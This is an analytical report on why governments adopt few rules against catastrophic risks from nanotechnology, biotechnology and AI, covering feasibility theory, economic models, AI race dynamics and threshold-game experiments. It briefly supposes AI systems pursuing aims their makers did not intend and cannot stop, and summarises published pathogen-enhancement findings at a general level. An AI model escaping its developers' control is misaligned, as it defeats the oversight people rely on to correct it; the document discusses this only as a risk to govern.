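# Political obstacles to governing catastrophic risks from nanotechnology, biotechnology and artificial intelligence

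## The risks, the three technologies and the idea of political feasibility

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. Some of these risks are natural, such as a large asteroid impact or a supervolcanic eruption. Others are anthropogenic, meaning that people cause them, by accident or on purpose. Nanotechnology, biotechnology and artificial intelligence (AI) have each prompted warnings of an anthropogenic catastrophe, and scientists, lawyers and officials have proposed many rules to prevent one. Governments have adopted few of them. Part of the reason is technical, since nobody knows how likely the catastrophes are, but much of it is political, because the people with the power to adopt rules answer to voters, employers, allies and rivals.

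### Definitions and odds

The usual definition doesn't specify how much damage counts as catastrophic. Sundaram and Mani (2025) describe several proposed thresholds in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who first defined the phrase, suggested ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of economic loss. In 2016 the Global Challenges Foundation, an organisation that studies such risks, proposed a higher threshold, the loss of a tenth of the world's population. In 2022 Kemp and colleagues proposed the loss of a quarter of the population together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food supply.

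The choice of threshold affects which events qualify. Counting deaths alone, the 1918 influenza pandemic easily meets the ten-million threshold, but even the highest estimate of its toll, 100 million, was only 5.4 per cent of the people then alive. Covid-19 caused about seven million recorded deaths and perhaps 20 million in all, so it reaches ten million only on the higher count. Sundaram and Mani regard the figures as arbitrary but settle on ten per cent, which today would mean roughly 800 million deaths.

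Existential risks are the most extreme catastrophic risks. *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (Beckstead and Ord, 2014) defines an existential risk as one that threatens humanity with premature extinction or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. The definition includes outcomes that people would survive, such as a permanent collapse of civilisation.

Beckstead and Ord begin their case for worrying more about human causes of extinction than natural ones by estimating the natural risk from how long humans have survived. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If natural hazards had a 1 in 500 chance of wiping them out in any given century, their chance of lasting this long would have been (1 − 1/500)^2,000, or about 1.8 per cent, so the true risk is probably lower. *Homo erectus*, an ancestor that survived for some 18,000 centuries,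 gives a tighter bound. At a risk of 1 in 5,000 per century, its chance of lasting that long would have been about 2.7 per cent. (Beckstead and Ord put it below 2 per cent, but this error does not undermine the argument.) The calculation assumes that natural hazards have stayed much the same. It also faces the objection that only a species that had survived could make it.

Humanity has no comparable record of surviving nuclear weapons or anything invented since, and its short record includes near misses. President Kennedy later put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord estimated the total chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 6, with 1 in 10 from AI whose aims conflict with human ones, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10,000 from volcanoes.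 Critics quoted by Sundaram and Mani call these subjective guesses that neglect much of the evidence. Mani and Michael Cassidy have argued that the chance of a civilisation-threatening eruption this century may be as high as 1 in 6. That figure is not directly comparable with Ord's for volcanoes, because such an eruption could do enormous damage without ending humanity's prospects. The separate numbers deserve little weight. The claim that human-made extinction is more likely than natural extinction rests on judgement, although there is evidence that natural extinction is rare.

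### Three feared catastrophes

Nanotechnology covers two very different things, nanomaterials and molecular manufacturing. Nanomaterials are particles, fibres and coatings with useful properties at the scale of billionths of a metre. Manufacturers already put them in ordinary products, and their hazards resemble those of other chemicals, such as harm to workers who inhale them. Molecular manufacturing is the proposed building of products atom by atom with programmable machines. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) calls it atomically precise manufacturing and describes a process that would turn a data file and common raw materials into a finished object. One fear is that it would make dangerous weapons easy to produce in quantity, including drones and centrifuges for enriching uranium. A more remote fear is that someone would misuse it to make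 tiny self-replicating machines that outcompete organic life and consume the earth's resources. Nobody has built such a system, and scientists dispute whether anyone could, so its risks are more speculative than those of biotechnology or artificial intelligence.

The worry in biotechnology is that someone will make a pathogen worse than anything in nature. Natural selection tends to limit how deadly diseases become, because a virus that kills its hosts too efficiently runs out of hosts. Laboratory work can remove that limit. Beckstead and Ord cite Australian researchers who in 2001 modified mousepox, a virus that does not normally kill mice, and accidentally raised its fatality rate to 60 per cent, even in mice immune to the original strain. By 2003 another team had raised the rate to 100 per cent, though it also found treatments. Other groups altered H5N1 bird flu so that it passed through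 the air between ferrets. Defenders say the flu experiments help with vaccines and disease surveillance, but opponents doubt this. Such work is called dual-use research because its results can serve both beneficial and harmful ends.

A catastrophe from biotechnology would probably require a single human pathogen that kills often, spreads easily and causes symptoms late. Researchers have increased lethality and transmissibility separately, in animals, but combining these traits in one human pathogen remains conjecture. In 2014, Beckstead and Ord still considered ordinary pandemics the greater threat. They expected engineered viruses to become harder to control than nuclear weapons, because making them takes relatively little knowledge and equipment.

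One concern about AI is deliberate misuse. Clarke and Whittlestone discuss systems that could help people with little expertise to make dangerous pathogens, or help a totalitarian regime to stay in power for an extremely long time. The other concern is loss of control, in which a system pursues aims that its makers did not intend and they cannot stop it. Experts have disagreed about this for years. When Müller and Bostrom surveyed the 100 most-cited AI researchers in 2012, the median respondent gave an 8 per cent chance to an "extremely bad" outcome from machines able to do most human jobs. A panel of about 20 leading researchers that met in 2009 was sceptical of any large-scale loss of control. Neither result is strong evidence, because only 29 of the 100 answered the survey and the panel did not explain its scepticism.

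Both also predate the technology at issue. In 2014 Beckstead and Ord wrote that AI with general abilities existed only in very primitive forms. That description no longer fits frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), which companies now sell to the public. Unlike molecular manufacturing, frontier AI already exists, but it is still uncertain whether its misuse or failure could do damage on a global scale.

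### What counts as governance

Governance is broader than regulation. It includes treaties and statutes, but also funders' grant conditions, professional norms and soft law, meaning codes, standards and commitments that no court can enforce. A virologist who wants to alter a strain of bird flu might be subject to all of these. A treaty forbids her to make a weapon, a statute requires a licence for her laboratory, and her funder requires a safety review before it releases the money. Her institute has a code of conduct, and her colleagues may disapprove if she publishes the full method.

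These instruments need the consent of different people. A treaty may need dozens of governments, whereas one agency can change the terms of its own grants, so an aim may be feasible through one instrument but not another. Existing arrangements mostly deal with one hazard at a time. Even in biosecurity and nuclear weapons, where governance is relatively advanced, Sundaram and Mani find it unclear whether anyone has planned for events on a catastrophic scale. New technologies add what Clarke and Whittlestone call the pacing problem: developers know more than the officials who oversee them, technology companies pay higher salaries, interest groups lobby to keep existing advantages, and the effects of an invention are hard to foresee while it is still easy to change course.

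### Political feasibility

Whether a proposed rule could pass is a question of political feasibility. In *Political Feasibility* (2012), Gilabert and Lawford-Smith complained that nobody had explored the concept systematically. They started from the rough idea that a state of affairs is feasible if people could actually bring it about, and refined it into two tests. *Feasibility Four Ways* (Hamlin 2017) reproduces both in full. Under the yes-or-no test, an outcome is infeasible if an agent's acting to bring it about, in given circumstances, would conflict with any hard constraint. The graded test compares outcomes by how likely the agent is to succeed if they try, given the soft constraints.

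Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, states both tests in terms of P(O | A), the probability of outcome O if someone takes action A. In the yes-or-no sense, O is feasible if at least one available action makes P(O | A) greater than zero. In the graded sense, the feasibility of O is the value of P(O | A) for the best available action. Hard constraints reduce the probability to zero. They include the laws of logic and physics, as well as temporary limits, such as the most money a builder could raise for a project. Soft constraints, which include economic arrangements, institutions, culture and other people's motives, lower the probability and can change.

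Lawford-Smith argues that the yes-or-no test rules out few serious political proposals, because hardly any of them break a law of nature. Gilabert (2017), in *Justice and Feasibility*, advises against restoring a simple verdict by calling everything below some fixed probability infeasible, since two options on the same side of the line may still differ greatly in their chances of success.

The political theorist David Wiens also questions the distinction between hard and soft constraints. He objects that money, institutions and motivation are finite, so supposedly soft constraints are subject to hard limits, and resources spent on one reform are unavailable for others. Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, replies that fixed limits and movable obstacles can coexist. In his example, the United States has the resources for a fairer and more efficient health system,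 but political culture and vested interests stand in the way, and persuasion or bargaining could get round them. This seems right as a defence of the distinction, but Wiens's point that reforms compete for resources still holds, since diplomats who spend a year on one treaty cannot spend that year on another.

A claim about feasibility is incomplete unless it specifies who would act, when, and what they would attempt. Suppose forty states draft a treaty to open high-security biological laboratories to international inspectors, and it takes effect only once every state with more than ten such laboratories has ratified it. One large state, Norland, has fifteen, and its president has promised never to admit an inspector. For the forty states, the chance of success this year is perhaps 1 in 50, however hard they try. Most people would call the treaty infeasible, though no hard constraint rules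 it out. Then Norland elects a president who campaigned for inspections. The chance is now perhaps 3 in 5, although the text, the laboratories and the forty states have not changed.

The old president, by contrast, could have brought the treaty into force in the first year by signing it, if his legislature would have followed him. Lawford-Smith counts other people's motives among the constraints on an agent but leaves out the agent's own, because a person can be able to act without being willing to. She also requires the agent to be a person or an organised body with a way of deciding together. The claim that "humanity" could stop making dangerous pathogens doesn't meet this requirement, because it doesn't identify anyone who could do it.

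The date matters because action now can change the odds later. While they wait for the election, the forty states could train inspectors and hold trial visits in their own laboratories. Gilabert argues that agents can have a duty to expand their future powers in this way. The states could also attempt a treaty that takes effect without Norland, which would have had far better prospects in the first year but would leave fifteen laboratories uninspected. Even after a treaty is adopted, a later president might withdraw. Political feasibility is therefore best understood as how likely a measure is to pass and stay in force if identifiable actors try to bring it about.

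The condition "if they try" is contentious. *Analyzing Feasibility Constraints* includes the objection that it ignores whatever keeps people from trying. In *The feasibility issue*, Southwood describes a champion swimmer who could easily complete a rescue but is too terrified of jellyfish to attempt it. In a milder political case, a minister who expects to lose office over a treaty may never propose it. Lawford-Smith would say that an act with bad consequences for the agent is still feasible, but a forecaster cannot ignore the minister's fear. One way to account for it is to change the agent and ask how likely campaigners are to get the minister to act, with her fear counted as a soft constraint on them.

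Judgements of feasibility can also do harm. If ministers, funders and campaigners hear that a treaty has no chance, they turn to other work, and the treaty fails for lack of support. The forecast then looks accurate, although it helped cause the failure. Southwood warns that misguided ideas about feasibility lead people to settle for less than they should, end debate too early and excuse those in power. Yet ignoring feasibility wastes effort that could have achieved something. Gilabert imagines strikers who can demand a 20 per cent raise, which they have very little chance of getting, or a 10 per cent raise, which they would very probably win. If they are very poor, the odds favour the smaller demand. The forty states face a similar choice between waiting for Norland and making a treaty without it.

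A forecast is less likely to become self-fulfilling when it specifies who would have to act, how and by when, because campaigners can then see what they would need to change. Whether poor prospects ever excuse a government from trying is a separate, ethical question.

The obstacles lie at three levels. The micro level covers individuals, such as voters who find extinction hard to imagine. The meso level covers organisations and institutions, such as a ministry that plans only as far as the next election. The macro level covers society, the economy and relations between states, such as two rivals that each fear falling behind. Norland's refusal might come from its president's temperament, from a legislature that blocks ratification or from suspicion that a rival will hide its laboratories. A change of president would remove only the first of these obstacles.

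## What economic and game-theoretic models predict

Economists and game theorists attribute the shortage of rules to incentives. They model governments, firms and researchers as having fairly simple aims, and work out how each would respond to the others. Such models can show who would have to behave differently for a treaty to succeed, though they cannot prove that it will fail. In some models the main obstacle lies in relations between states, while in others the obstacles within a single country are enough to explain the neglect.

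### Paying for protection that everyone shares

Protection against a global catastrophe is a global public good, meaning that it benefits every country, including those that did not help pay for it. Suppose a measure costs $20 billion a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $100 trillion loss by 0.1 percentage points. It prevents an expected loss of $100 billion a year, five times its cost. But a country that would bear 10 per cent of the loss gains only $10 billion a year, so it would not pay for the measure alone. A country that would bear 25 per cent gains $25 billion, so it would benefit even if it paid the full cost.

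The example assumes that each government counts only its own losses. Ten countries with 10 per cent each could split the bill, each paying $2 billion for a $10 billion gain. Any one of them would do better by leaving the other nine to pay, but if enough of them do this, the measure lapses. A group of three is more stable. Each member pays about $6.7 billion for the same gain, and if one leaves, the other two only break even. They might then drop the measure, and the member that left could lose its protection.

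A large country cannot buy every kind of protection. Beckstead and Ord point out that for some threats a single non-compliant state could cause severe problems. If one country lets its laboratories work carelessly on dangerous viruses, high standards everywhere else don't stop a virus from escaping there.

Similar incentives operate within countries. *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), a policy brief from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that the costs of regulation fall on a few industries and regulators while the benefits are spread across everyone. A rule might cost ten companies $100 million a year each and be worth $10 a year to each of 300 million people. The public would gain $3 billion and the companies would lose $1 billion, but the companies would hire lobbyists and hardly anyone would give up a day to defend $10. If the rule worked, the disaster it was meant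 to prevent wouldn't happen, so the people it protected would have no reason to notice.

Future people widen the gap because they can neither pay nor vote. If the catastrophe in the first example would also cost people not yet born $300 trillion, the value of the measure rises from $100 billion to $400 billion a year. The country with a 10 per cent share of the present loss still values it at only $10 billion a year, so it declines. Short election cycles add to the problem, because a minister who pays for prevention now may be out of office long before it matters.

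The brief also estimates what protection is worth to the world. World output of $70 trillion a year, discounted at 3 per cent, has a present value of more than $2,000 trillion. The brief assumes a 10 per cent chance of technological catastrophe over a century, or about 0.1 per cent a year, and a loss of a tenth of that value if one occurs, which gives an expected loss of $200 billion a year. The 10 per cent probability came from participants at a 2008 conference on global risks, so the estimate is no more reliable than their guess.

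### What a single country would gain

The public-goods argument suggests that even a large country may find prevention not worth the cost. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, dispute this for the United States, using the cost-benefit test that American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, a much higher threshold than most definitions use. They consider a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, including prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens and research on AI safety. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years.

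Shulman and Thornley judge that the package would cut the chance of a global catastrophe, meaning one that kills at least five billion people, by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade. The world has fewer than nine billion people, so an American's chance of dying in such an event is at least 5/9, and the package lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation. The US Department of Transportation's lowest value for a life saved through small reductions in risk is about $7 million, which makes the total $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume the government pays everything at the start and benefits only after ten years. Discounting at 7 per cent a year leaves $1.27 trillion / 1.07^10, or $646 billion.

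That is well above the cost, even without counting benefits to people in other countries. Some 80 per cent of it, about $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive, so the argument doesn't depend on counting future generations.

The weakest step is the assumption that the package would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a great many worlds that fit the present evidence, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This is a judgement, though they consider 0.5 points a better estimate. On their cautious values, the package would break even if it reduced the risk by about 0.06 points. They derive a total risk of 1.85 per cent per decade from Ord's figures, which are also subjective. If the true risk were a tenth of that, the package would have to remove about a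 third of it to break even.

Their argument about ordinary pandemics is firmer because it relies on events that have happened. By one estimate, Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and pandemics as damaging have occurred about once a century, although that rate is based on very few cases. Cutting the yearly chance of such a pandemic from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures in the package would cost. The United States spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019.

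If this is right, free riding between countries cannot be the main reason the United States spends so little. It is in the position of the country that bears 25 per cent of the loss, yet it does not act. Free riding still matters for more expensive measures. Shulman and Thornley imagine a $1 trillion programme that also cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, it would fail a US cost-benefit test but would be worth funding for a coalition of countries.

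The neglect of cheaper measures must have a cause within the country. Shulman and Thornley suggest that people find the danger hard to grasp, and that anyone who campaigns against it bears much of the burden but receives a tiny part of the benefit. Politicians and regulators have little to gain from taking up a cause that few voters have heard of. These obstacles are at the micro and meso levels, in individuals and institutions. They are easier to overcome than a deadlock between states because a legislature can change its own budget without waiting for anyone else.

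Shulman and Thornley add that the tool for change already exists, because American agencies have had to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations since the Reagan administration. But the requirement applies mainly to rules that an agency has already decided to propose, so it helps less with catastrophic risks, where the problem is that nobody proposes rules.

### Risks that nobody remembers

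Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, applied cost-benefit analysis to catastrophes in his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. He considered only events that could threaten the survival of all humanity, such as an asteroid impact or a terrorist attack with an engineered pathogen. Wiener (2005), in *Book Reviews*, writes that Posner tried to show that precautions are worth their cost even if people care very little about unlikely events. Posner valued each life at $50,000, while the US government used about $7 million for health regulations. He counted the six billion people then alive and an arbitrary six billion future people, which put the loss from extinction at $600 trillion, and still found that serious spending was justified.

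Posner accepted that economic theory does not support the low figure, because the value people put on their lives barely changes as an already small risk gets smaller. At $7 million per life, the loss of the six billion people then alive would come to $42 quadrillion. Posner had therefore understated his own case, although Wiener considered many of his other numbers rough guesses at quantities that are hard to estimate.

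The review also contrasted the rare catastrophes Posner wrote about with the "tragedy of the commons", in which people ruin a shared resource because each gains by taking more. Overuse usually produces warning signs. Fishers see their catches shrink and prices rise, and they can agree on limits before the stock collapses. Governments similarly agreed to phase out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. A rare catastrophe may come without warning and leave nobody able to learn from it.

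Wiener (2016), in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, gives three reasons why societies neglect global catastrophic risks. First, people tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall an example, and nobody can recall a global catastrophe. Second, large numbers numb people, so a billion deaths may seem hardly worse than a million. Third, the law fails to deter, because a company can never pay out more than it owns. A company worth $10 billion that runs a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $100 trillion of damage imposes an expected loss of $10 billion on the world, but its own expected liability is only $1 million. It would therefore refuse a $5 million precaution that removed the danger entirely.

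Liability cannot be enforced after a catastrophe that leaves no courts. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), an interview about using liability law against AI companies, Weil observes that whoever destroys the world also dies, but that the prospect of their own death deters them less than the loss of eight billion people and all future civilisation would warrant. Zeckhauser's *Economics of Catastrophes* likewise notes that neither insurance nor liability would have worked for nuclear war. Liability can still deter large accidents if their risk is correlated with that of smaller, more likely ones, as a comment in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* points out. A developer that expects lawsuits over minor failures may take precautions that also prevent a major one.

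Wiener's account predicts that experts will worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, although the public usually worries more about vivid dangers it has experienced. The evidence on how people judge rare risks is mixed. Wiener's review cites psychologists who found that people sometimes overestimate rare and dreaded dangers while neglecting routine ones. Public concern may depend largely on whether an event has made the danger easy to picture. Since Covid-19, for example, a warning about pandemics needs less explanation than one about self-replicating machines.

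Even a public that took rare risks seriously might choose badly, because a precaution against one catastrophe can cause another. Wiener's example is a military intervention to disarm terrorists that sets off chaos, during which someone steals biological weapons.

### Research risk as an externality

Dangerous research creates an externality, a cost that falls on someone other than the person who causes it. When a virologist alters a strain of bird flu, her institute receives the grant and the publications, but any resulting pandemic would affect everyone. Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie argue in *Beyond risk-benefit analysis* (2016) that existing safety methods work well when the risk is local, as it is in most laboratories, but badly for pathogens that could start a pandemic, where even a very low chance of an accident may be unacceptable.

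Suppose an experiment is worth $3 million to a laboratory and carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a pandemic costing $10 trillion. The expected harm is $100 million, but the laboratory bears almost none of it, so it runs the experiment. If it had to pay that $100 million or insure against it, it would drop the experiment or look for a safer way to answer the same question. Both the working paper and the Future of Humanity Institute's brief favour making research institutions bear some of these costs.

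The method needs a credible estimate of the chance of an accident, and even specialists may disagree widely about it. It must also account for benefits to people who didn't pay for the research, such as those protected by a vaccine the experiment contributes to. A charge for the harm alone would stop some research worth doing. Politically, though, the externality is easier to correct than free riding between states, because a public funder can act without a treaty, although it has no control over laboratories funded elsewhere.

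### Racing to be first

Competing developers may take risks that none of them would take alone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this for teams trying to build the first very powerful AI, and suggests that the model also fits other technologies where coming first brings a large advantage.

In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, n teams compete to build AI. Each team has a capability c, set at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it regards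 a rival's success as no better than a disaster. When μ is high, capability matters more to winning than skipping precautions does. Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Each of the n teams then has a 1/n chance of winning. If a team lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se to it, where e is the enmity between teams. But the risk of disaster also rises by ε in the 1/n of cases that the team would have won anyway. The expected gain equals the expected loss when se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), which rises with the number of teams and their enmity, and falls to zero once μ reaches en.

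If every capability is public, the leader need only consider the runner-up. Let s be the leader's safety level and Δ its advantage in capability. To overtake, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its expected payoff would then be about s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it let the leader win. It therefore competes only when s is greater than Δ/e. To prevent this, the leader keeps its safety down to Δ/e, which is very low when its lead is narrow.

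There is also a case in which each team knows only its own capability, and weak teams gamble. With μ set at 2, so that the full range of skill counts twice as much as the full range of safety, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
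| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know how their capabilities compare. Two bitter rivals without this information take full precautions, but once they have it, the chance of disaster is 42 per cent. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader has a reason to hurry if it knows its rival is close.

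The pattern has exceptions. With two teams and μ and e both at 0.5, the risk is 67 per cent when all capabilities are public and 78 per cent when each team knows only its own, though it is still lowest, at 50 per cent, when teams know no capabilities at all. Adding teams can also lower the risk slightly. If μ is 4, e is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that had no need to take risks.

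These percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes that a team without precautions is certain to cause a disaster, that all teams dislike one another equally and that they understand the risk correctly. It also includes no regulator and no second chance. The model does support the conclusion that fewer teams, less enmity and a smaller reward for cutting corners usually make a race safer. Armstrong and his co-authors suggest encouraging groups to merge, share technology or agree on common aims. Judging whether actual AI companies behave like these teams requires evidence about their conduct.

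The model describes teams with no agreement to check, so its finding about information does not necessarily count against verification, the checking by inspection or other means that parties keep an agreement. An inspector who reveals that two rivals are nearly even may make both more anxious, but without inspection neither can trust the other to keep a promised level of safety. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make trust harder to build. Inspection is riskiest if it discloses capabilities before the rivals have accepted any limits.

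### The unilateralist's curse

Agents can make harmful decisions even when they aren't rivals. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider agents who all want the common good and can each take a step that affects everyone. If each follows its own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is best. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

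Suppose several laboratories know how to make a virus more contagious, and that publishing the method would do more harm than good. Each laboratory independently has a probability p of wrongly concluding that publishing would do more good, in which case it publishes. The chance that at least one of n laboratories publishes is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.1, this is 41 per cent for five laboratories and 88 per cent for twenty. Even if p is only 0.01, the chance for twenty is 18 per cent. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares the problem with the winner's curse at auctions. The winning bidder may have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less, and the laboratory that publishes is similarly the one that rates the danger lowest.

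The calculation holds only if the laboratories err independently. If all twenty rely on the same mistaken report, they err together, and the chance of publication stays near 10 per cent. If they talk to one another first, an optimistic laboratory may change its mind. Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which an agent gives weight to what the others would do before acting alone.

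*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* replies that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that the historical record does not support the principle of conformity. This is a serious objection to conformity as a general rule, since conformity would also have restrained people who acted alone and were right. The objection is weaker where a mistake could kill millions and nobody could reverse it.

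Giving everyone a veto creates the opposite error. If a good treaty needs the consent of twenty states, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one of them blocks it. It matters a great deal which decisions require consent, because rules that make it hard for one laboratory to release something dangerous resemble those that let one government easily block a safeguard.

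### Acting too early or too late

The models described so far assume that actors can roughly estimate the danger, but with a new technology they often can't. This leads to what Clarke and Whittlestone call the "Collingridge dilemma". Early on, a rule would be easy to impose, but nobody knows what it should require. Later the effects are clearer, but a rule is harder to impose because companies have built factories, customers depend on the product and the industry has interests to defend.

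Waiting to regulate can be tolerable for ordinary hazards. Clarke and Whittlestone mention late nineteenth-century New York, where the unregulated spread of alternating-current power lines led to a cluster of deaths. The deaths gave the city a reason to regulate, and it was still able to do so. With a global catastrophe, people may learn nothing by waiting, because the first clear evidence is the disaster itself. Wiener concludes that this inability to learn from experience, more than uncertainty itself, is the best reason to act in advance.

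The dilemma depends only on knowledge and vested interests both growing with time. The pacing problem, in which oversight falls behind technology, leaves less time to act. The Future of Humanity Institute notes that Hiroshima was bombed only six years after Einstein wrote to warn President Roosevelt about atomic weapons. Clarke and Whittlestone expect AI to worsen the problem in other fields by speeding up research, including on pathogens.

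Governments can work around both problems. They can fund the study of a technology before regulating it, or pass a rule that expires unless the legislature renews it. Both steps are easier than predicting the future, but officials still have to find money and attention for them when there is no emergency.

### Different predictions for the three fields

The models' predictions differ by technology, depending on how many actors there are, how easily outsiders can see the work, and how much the technology is worth to companies and armies.

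For nanotechnology, the models make different predictions about nanomaterials and molecular manufacturing. Many firms sell nanomaterials openly, and the likely harms are familiar to regulators and can be compensated through the courts. The models therefore predict ordinary product-safety rules, with manufacturers resisting the expensive ones. Molecular manufacturing has no working system and no industry to lobby against controls, and it has caused no accidents. Rules would cost little, but hardly anyone has a reason to propose them. A technical breakthrough could change this quickly. The Future of Humanity Institute warns that the first country with such a technology might gain economic power fast and produce new weapons in large quantities. Those advantages would give countries a reason to race for it.

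Many biotechnology laboratories are capable of dangerous work, which makes this the field most exposed to the unilateralist's curse. Inspection is difficult because the equipment is modest and the work is hard to tell from legitimate medicine. The few experiments that cause most concern probably have little commercial value compared with the rest of the industry, so the lobby for them should be small. Public funders can attach conditions to the ones they pay for. Military interest is harder to predict. Shulman and Thornley note that many countries ran bioweapons programmes in the twentieth century, but a contagious weapon can also infect the side that uses it. The models predict that national oversight of publicly funded research will be easier to achieve than international inspection, and that private and foreign laboratories will be the main gap in oversight.

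Frontier AI has fewer actors because training the most capable models costs so much. With fewer teams, a race is usually safer and an agreement needs fewer parties. Outsiders can see the finished products and the large data centres, but not how much care a developer takes before release. Frontier AI's enormous commercial and military value raises the reward for winning and gives companies and governments a reason to resist delay. Economic and game-theoretic models predict that developers will accept commitments that require little of them and oppose any rule that slows them but not their rivals. If powerful AI models become cheap to build or copy, the number of actors will grow, and the unilateralist's curse will become a problem alongside the race.

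## Experiments and surveys on voters, publics and negotiators

Game theory predicts that governments will spend too little on protection they all share, and that politicians will neglect dangers few voters think about. To test these predictions, economists and psychologists have run experiments in which groups of students must pool money or risk losing it, and political scientists have compared what voters say about prevention with how they vote. Most of this work concerns climate change, floods and storms, so it applies to pathogens and AI only by analogy.

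### Games with a threshold

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced a game that many later researchers have adapted. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later study that repeats the game, describes the rules. Six players each start with €40 and pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reaches €120, the players keep whatever they have not paid in. If it falls short, they lose that money with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the version.

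When the probability of loss was 90 per cent, half of the groups reached the target and the others narrowly missed it. At 50 per cent only one group in ten succeeded, and at 10 per cent none did. A player who pays an equal share of the target, €20, keeps €20 if the group succeeds. If nobody pays, each player keeps an average of €4 at 90 per cent risk, €20 at 50 per cent and €36 at 10 per cent. Groups facing the lowest risk therefore did better by failing. The failures at 90 per cent are surprising, because success was worth five times as much as paying nothing.

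The result at 10 per cent is less discouraging for anyone worried about unlikely catastrophes than it looks, because players had to give up half their money in the game to be safe. Someone who refuses to pay €20 to remove a 10 per cent risk of losing €40 might gladly pay 40 cents. Relative to what they protect, many measures against pandemics cost closer to the 40 cents than to the €20.

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested how groups act to avoid a shared loss when its size or the threshold for avoiding it is uncertain. They divided 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany into groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at 10 cents each and up to ten more at €1 each, and every chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group. In the basic version, each player lost €15 if the group bought fewer than 150 chips. Before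 buying, each player proposed a group target and pledged a personal contribution, but neither was binding. In other versions, a spinning wheel determined the size of the loss, the threshold or both after everyone had paid.

| Version of the game | Average pledge per player | Average total bought by a group | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss and threshold both known | 14.7 chips | 150.9 chips | 8 of 10 |
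| Loss between €10 and €20 | 14.4 chips | 155.5 chips | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold between 100 and 200 chips | 15.8 chips | 77.2 chips | 0 of 10 |
| Loss and threshold both uncertain | 15.5 chips | 79.9 chips | 0 of 10 |

Cooperation collapsed when the threshold was uncertain, but uncertainty about the damage did not reduce it. The incentives explain why. With a known threshold of 150 chips, an equal share is 15 chips, which cost €6. If the other nine players have paid their shares, a player who buys nothing saves €6 but loses €15 in the catastrophe and another 75 cents from the missing chips. Paying is therefore in her interest as long as she trusts the others to pay. A loss that varies between €10 and €20 still averages €15, so the calculation stays the same.

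If the threshold may lie anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, each extra chip in that range cuts the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to each player. Every chip also pays each player 5 cents, so a €1 chip returns 20 cents to its buyer and €2 to the group. The group would do best to buy all 200, but each player does better by leaving the €1 chips to others.

Players were also less likely to keep their pledges when they didn't know the threshold. When they knew it, 98 per cent gave at least what they had pledged, but when they didn't, 82 per cent gave less in one version and 75 per cent in the other. Many still bought their ten cheap chips, so they cared somewhat about the group, but they would not buy the expensive ones needed for safety.

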